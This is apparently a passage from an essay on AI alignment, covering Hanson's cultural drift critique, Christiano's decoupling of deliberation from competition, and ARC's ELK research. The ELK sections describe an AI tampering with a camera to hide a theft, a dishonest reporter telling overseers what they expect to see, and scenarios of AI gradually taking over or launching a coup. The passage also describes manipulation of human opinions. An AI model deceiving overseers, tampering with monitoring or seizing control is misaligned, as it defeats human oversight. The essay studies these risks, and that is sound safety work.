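In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson worried that a long period of reflection might never end. He was responding to proposals for periods lasting from centuries to perhaps a million years. He argued that small, correlated choices routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort, and that preventing all such change for centuries would require what could fairly be called a "world government". He also expected people to grow used to a static world of discussion about values, and many to come to see it as ideal. If ending the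 reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Ord has called this a straw man. In his comments on Dai's 2026 post, he said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed stopping all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading people throughout the galaxy, until the risk was low or clearly unavoidable. This answers the charge that reflection means freezing ordinary life, but not Hanson's observation about ordinary change. Even with every radical technology on hold, attitudes could shift over centuries in ways that nobody chose or could easily undo.

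The criticism applies less to Christiano's version, because competition and technology continue, and people can finish deliberating at different times without a general vote to end deliberation. Hanson's worry about the veto applies more directly to Christiano's temporary restrictions, which could become permanent if the people who enforce them also decide when others are ready.

### Cultural drift

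Hanson later developed an argument close to Dai's. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a driver who stays on the road only while the car's speed, the bends and the driver's reactions are within certain limits. Cultures stay adaptive only if variety among them and selection are sufficient for how fast their surroundings and norms change. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and any that went badly wrong were soon replaced through war, famine and disease. Today, Hanson sees a single dominant elite culture, rapid change and very little selection. He makes an exception for technology and business practices, which individuals can easily vary and where he thinks innovation is going well.

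His main evidence is falling fertility. He expects population and innovation to decline, and he expects small religious groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, to dominate within a few centuries. At that rate, such a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years, but only if its birth rate held and nearly all its children stayed in the group throughout.

There is also a simpler explanation for low fertility. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) reports research with Patrick Norrick that attributes the decline to modern life making childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. People could respond to those costs even if their norms had not drifted at random. Hanson could reply that a well-adapted culture would have found a way to offset the costs. Either way, birth rates are evidence about whether a culture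 can sustain itself, but they provide little evidence about Dai's premise that standards of reasoning decay.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic objection. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should, so the complaint must come from someone who values the liberal culture. Hanson agreed in the comments that the concern was about losing things we value, and said that the outside view was meant to show people that their culture was under threat. For Christiano's plan, this means that bringing back selection would not necessarily improve deliberation, because a culture that survives well may still be bad at working out what is worthwhile.

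*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a blogger who interviewed Hanson, reports that he expects truth-seeking, which he holds sacred, to disappear in a future with harsher competition. The blogger thought it was probably too useful to disappear. The post quotes the cultural evolution researchers Boyd and Richerson, who think that specialised institutions for producing knowledge now evolve on their own and depend less on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd is wrong about population. But if scientific institutions can improve through their own norms and incentives, that weakens Dai's claim that only rivalry between whole societies keeps reasoning sound.

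Hanson sees few attractive ways to restore selection. Splitting the world into insular groups would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm. He thinks human-level AI could add to the selection pressure on cultures, but only if AI systems were free to develop cultures independently of human ones. Alice's AI would not be free to do that, because it works for her.

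## What the goal implies for choosing research problems

Decoupling deliberation from competition requires AI that competes well, so alignment methods must not make AI much slower, less capable, or more expensive to run. If a safe AI costs ten times as much to run as an unsafe one, a user may switch to the unsafe one and hope nothing goes wrong.

On AXRP, Christiano explained why people can't easily refuse to use AI they distrust. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, someone who refuses to use it has no comparable alternative, and getting everyone to refuse together may be very hard. Waiting to see what goes wrong is also risky. He imagined 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. By the time people realised things were going badly, the AI systems might have taken over the machinery people would need to replace them. He thought people would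 probably lose control gradually, like a rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold accountable.

### Safety and influence without a theory of value

Decoupling makes another part of alignment easier. An AI that had to build the best possible future would need to know what that future is, which nobody knows. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, Alice's AI only has to keep her safe and gain flexible influence. This is much less demanding than giving AI a complete account of human values.

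In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a research programme around this lower bar at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values and did not try to design an AI that is good at philosophy. They argued that if AI keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

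Christiano and colleagues illustrated the need for competitive methods with an AI trained only to bake delicious cakes. It becomes extremely intelligent, launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten forever. They hoped to obtain the skills and knowledge that this training would have produced without creating such an AI, and then let people use them for better purposes. If this worked, nobody would have to give up ability to be safe.

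People would still need to know whether their AI was keeping them safe, and a very capable AI may do things they can't understand.

### The diamond and the camera

Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to understand. The owner watches through a camera. The AI contains a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner rates samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

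One successful plan stops the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond but tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The owner can't use the footage to tell these plans apart. But the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly in the second case. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to report such facts.

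The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible, but they doubted it would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also disliked the idea of people needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

A more direct approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions using what the predictor has computed. Developers could train it on easy cases, such as when a weak AI tampers so clumsily that people notice, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

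But two different reporters would pass this training: an honest one that translates the predictor's understanding into human terms, and a dishonest one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. They give the same answers in easy cases, where people believe the truth. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the dishonest reporter answers that the diamond is safe. If the training data contains human mistakes, training even favours the dishonest reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes.

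The researchers looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. For example, the builder might favour reporters whose answers are consistent across many situations, since a reporter that merely tells people what they expect may contradict itself. The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent. The researchers found counterexamples to all of their proposals, though they thought some of the proposals would help in practice. In the comments on the report, ARC suggested using many different reporters and checking whether any reports tampering.

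A solution must also produce a new model that runs about as fast as the original and does its original task about as well. This made ARC wary of changing the predictor's training to make its inner workings easier to understand. Parts of a neural network that respond to several unrelated things are hard to interpret, but they may also work better. One commenter was more hopeful, because the human brain performs very well and seems easier to interpret than research on neural networks would suggest. If the commenter is right, Alice may not have to give up much performance for an AI she can understand.

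Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, meaning one that works however training shapes the AI's internal reasoning, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In a later forum review, written after a 2022 prize contest, one reader said that ELK was still an open problem to the best of their knowledge.

### Questions with clear answers

The researchers restricted ELK to questions that already mean something to people and would have an unambiguous answer if people knew what was going on. "Is the diamond still in the room?" qualifies, even if the thief used technology no human understands, but "Is this really a strawberry?" may not qualify if an AI assembled the object from scratch, because people have never had to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry.

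Alice most needs to know why people look safe. They may look safe because the AI protected them and they carried on with their lives. But the people on camera could also be actors, machines built to resemble humans, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In those cases, the AI only has to tell Alice that the ordinary explanation is false, without explaining the alternative.

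Christiano and colleagues thought such questions might be enough because, in a future that is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, and if that becomes hard to tell, something has already gone wrong. Xu added in the comments at ARC that the world might become strange much faster than people could understand it. He hoped that clear answers to simple questions would give AI systems a reason to provide "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate". This closely resembles the protected community that Christiano imagines in the decoupling post.

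One commenter worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are competent to make all the relevant judgements. Human concepts reflect many details of how people happen to see the world, and a powerful search could find the cases where those details mislead them. When another reader raised a related concern, ARC asked for concrete cases in which people might reasonably disagree but the wrong answer would be catastrophic. Asking for such cases is a fair way to direct research, but it gives less assurance about a deployed system, because a very capable AI may find cases that nobody in a comment thread thought of.

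### From a safe tomorrow to a good future

Alice can't judge a plan that will take centuries, even if she gets honest answers about tomorrow. The ELK report sketches a way around this called indirect normativity. It defines a good outcome by what people would conclude after a suitable process, without describing the outcome itself.

Suppose Alice's AI is deciding whether to lock her door. It predicts two versions of Alice, one who spends tomorrow behind a locked door and one who doesn't, and she can ask it about both. If one of them went without food, she will probably prefer that the other make the next decision. She can also choose someone else, perhaps because she is about to die or because another person seems wiser. The person she chooses, H₁, then chooses H₂, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the final person in the chain would like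 best.

No AI could predict in any detail what that person would think, but Christiano and colleagues hoped it wouldn't have to. The AI can work out that people will be unhappy if they end up without power, which is reason enough to keep them safe and gain flexible influence for them. An unaligned AI with long-term plans has to reason similarly about resources that its own future copies will use. If no AI can gain influence over the distant future, Alice's AI loses little by concentrating on the near future.

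The chain could still go wrong even if each choice is very likely to be safe. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of choosing a successor who leads the process permanently astray. The chance of getting through 100 choices safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 0.1% chance of error, it rises to about 90%. Real people can sometimes correct earlier mistakes, so these figures only show how much safety depends on that ability. The researchers accepted this risk because people already face it. Each day, people make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have to trust that person to choose well. The researchers' priority was to let people who change cautiously stay competitive.

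The AI might also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to gain resources for them. To remove this incentive, the researchers proposed that people judge futures other than their own. Christiano also saw that someone judging their own future might realise the AI made a mistake years ago but keep quiet, because they would never have existed if the AI had acted differently. He wasn't sure how to handle this.

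These predictions are meant to guide the AI's actions while people continue to deliberate for themselves. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a commenter worried that AI might lock in desires that people would rather not have, such as a wish to hurt others to get ahead. Christiano replied that his kind of alignment solution does not replace people deciding how to reflect and what to value. He said that if AI takes part in moral deliberation, people should decide when and how, instead of accepting whatever happens to their values because "we need to deploy this AI now in order to remain competitive". He also said that every proposal he had seen for AI to replace normal moral deliberation seemed really bad to him.

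This leaves the commenter's example unresolved. A cruel person given time, safety and a capable AI may become kinder, but may also become better at cruelty. Other people would need some way to limit the harm, and an AI that serves its owner won't necessarily provide one.

### Manipulation that looks like ordinary life

ELK can reveal that a camera has been tampered with, but it may not reveal that someone's opinions have been manipulated. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and very carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point in those five years, so asking the AI simple questions about what happened wouldn't expose the manipulation.

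The tentative solution relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone deliberately causes it. Beforehand, Alice doesn't much care which of many advertisements she sees, so her AI can consider many possible versions of her, each of whom saw a different one. If almost all of them think that filling the world with paperclips would be bad, the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees, even if it doesn't know how the advertisement worked.

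Averaging like this can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people reason well only in air of a certain composition, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad. If the AI averaged over all possible mixtures, it would treat madness as the normal result. The researchers suggested favouring conditions similar to those people are adapted to. That might work for air, but people are not adapted to talking with AI systems far more capable than themselves.

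Dai asked why the method wouldn't filter out good arguments as well as bad ones. ARC replied that it would filter out anything that significantly changed a person's values unless the person specifically wanted it. If Alice can't tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating her, the method doesn't help her: "you're on your own". An early agreement not to use powerful AI advisers might help, but the time for such agreements "rapidly approaches and passes".

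### The work that intent alignment leaves

To enforce rules against manipulation, people first need to define it. The averaging method suggests testing whether Alice would probably have reached a different conclusion if some detail she didn't care about had been different. But this test would mistake a new moral insight for manipulation if she found it only because she happened to pick up the one book that contained it. Another test is whether she would still accept the influence after learning how it worked. This test is more plausible, but a skilled manipulator might also change what she is willing to accept.

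In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai wrote that a sane civilisation would already have large numbers of people studying how to define manipulation, how to make and enforce agreements against it, and how to find good standards of reasoning and get many people to adopt them. In 2021, he thought almost nobody was doing so. Researchers have since measured how far chatbots can change people's opinions and priorities, but these measurements don't establish whether people should welcome the changes.

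Some people might want to make early agreements about power, such as dividing up space in advance and promising never to fight over it. Christiano doubted that they could understand the situation well enough to agree directly on a fair division. He thought they might do better to agree on a decision process flexible enough to handle surprises. Research could then focus on which processes rivals would accept before they know who will win, and on how to stop the winner from abandoning the agreed process.

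ELK could help with enforcement. In one of the ELK report's examples, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and the factory might secretly be making tiny drones to kill people. If a treaty banned such drones, inspectors would need to know what the factory was for. ELK is supposed to answer unambiguous questions of this kind. ELK wouldn't settle whether a political campaign had broken a rule against manipulation.

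Limits on irreversible commitments also matter to indirect normativity. The method relies on later people being able to revise what earlier people thought. If someone locked in a creed near the start of the chain, everyone after them would lose that ability. Deciding which commitments to forbid is partly a legal and political problem, and making AI systems refuse to enforce them is partly a technical one.

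### How much effort these problems deserve

Christiano considered the value lost to bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment. On AXRP, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and his guesses for failures of deliberation also came to about 20%. He thought the problem of bad deliberation received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment as alignment. He called this a strong initial case for people who care about the very long term to prioritize it.

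Suppose that doubling the effort on manipulation or enforceable norms would prevent as much harm as doubling the effort on alignment. One more researcher would then do 10 to 100 times as much good in the neglected field, because doubling the effort there takes far fewer people. That advantage would disappear if each doubling achieved only a tenth to a hundredth as much as it does in alignment. This could be true if nobody knows how to make progress on manipulation or enforceable norms, but it is hard to know when so few people are trying.

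Christiano still said he would prioritise these problems less than Dai would, because he was more optimistic that deliberation would go well. He also thought some people who care about the long term might have skills and interests better suited to these problems than to alignment.

Christiano's argument on AXRP suggests a way to choose among research problems. He expects AI to speed up history so much that many future dangers, such as a nuclear war after years of very rapid change, will arise in a civilisation run largely by AI systems, which can help deal with them. The problems left to people today are those that arise before AI is competent enough to play a significant role in solving them. Apart from misalignment, he was most scared that humanity would go wrong in working out what it wants during this early period. There may be few chances to correct such a mistake, because people who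 have gone down a bad path may be happy with where they ended up.

By this standard, people need to decide soon what AI advisers may do and which commitments AI may enforce, because those choices could affect all later deliberation. They can leave the deepest questions of ethics for later. The limited pause that Christiano now favours would also give people more time to make those decisions.

Dai also raises the possibility of working on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. A technical account of good philosophical reasoning might let developers build AI that can do it. He suggests that such an account might be unnecessary, at least for preventing huge losses from bad deliberation, if people found good standards of reasoning and ways to spread and enforce them. A solution to metaphilosophy could let AI do much of the thinking that better standards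 would leave to people.

METR found that models are worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is only one test and models may improve, but it is a reason to be careful about relying on AI to judge such arguments. Chatbots can already change people's opinions, so people could come under strong pressure from AI arguments before AI is good at telling them which arguments are sound. ELK wouldn't remove this problem, because an AI can honestly report everything it knows and still be bad at philosophy.
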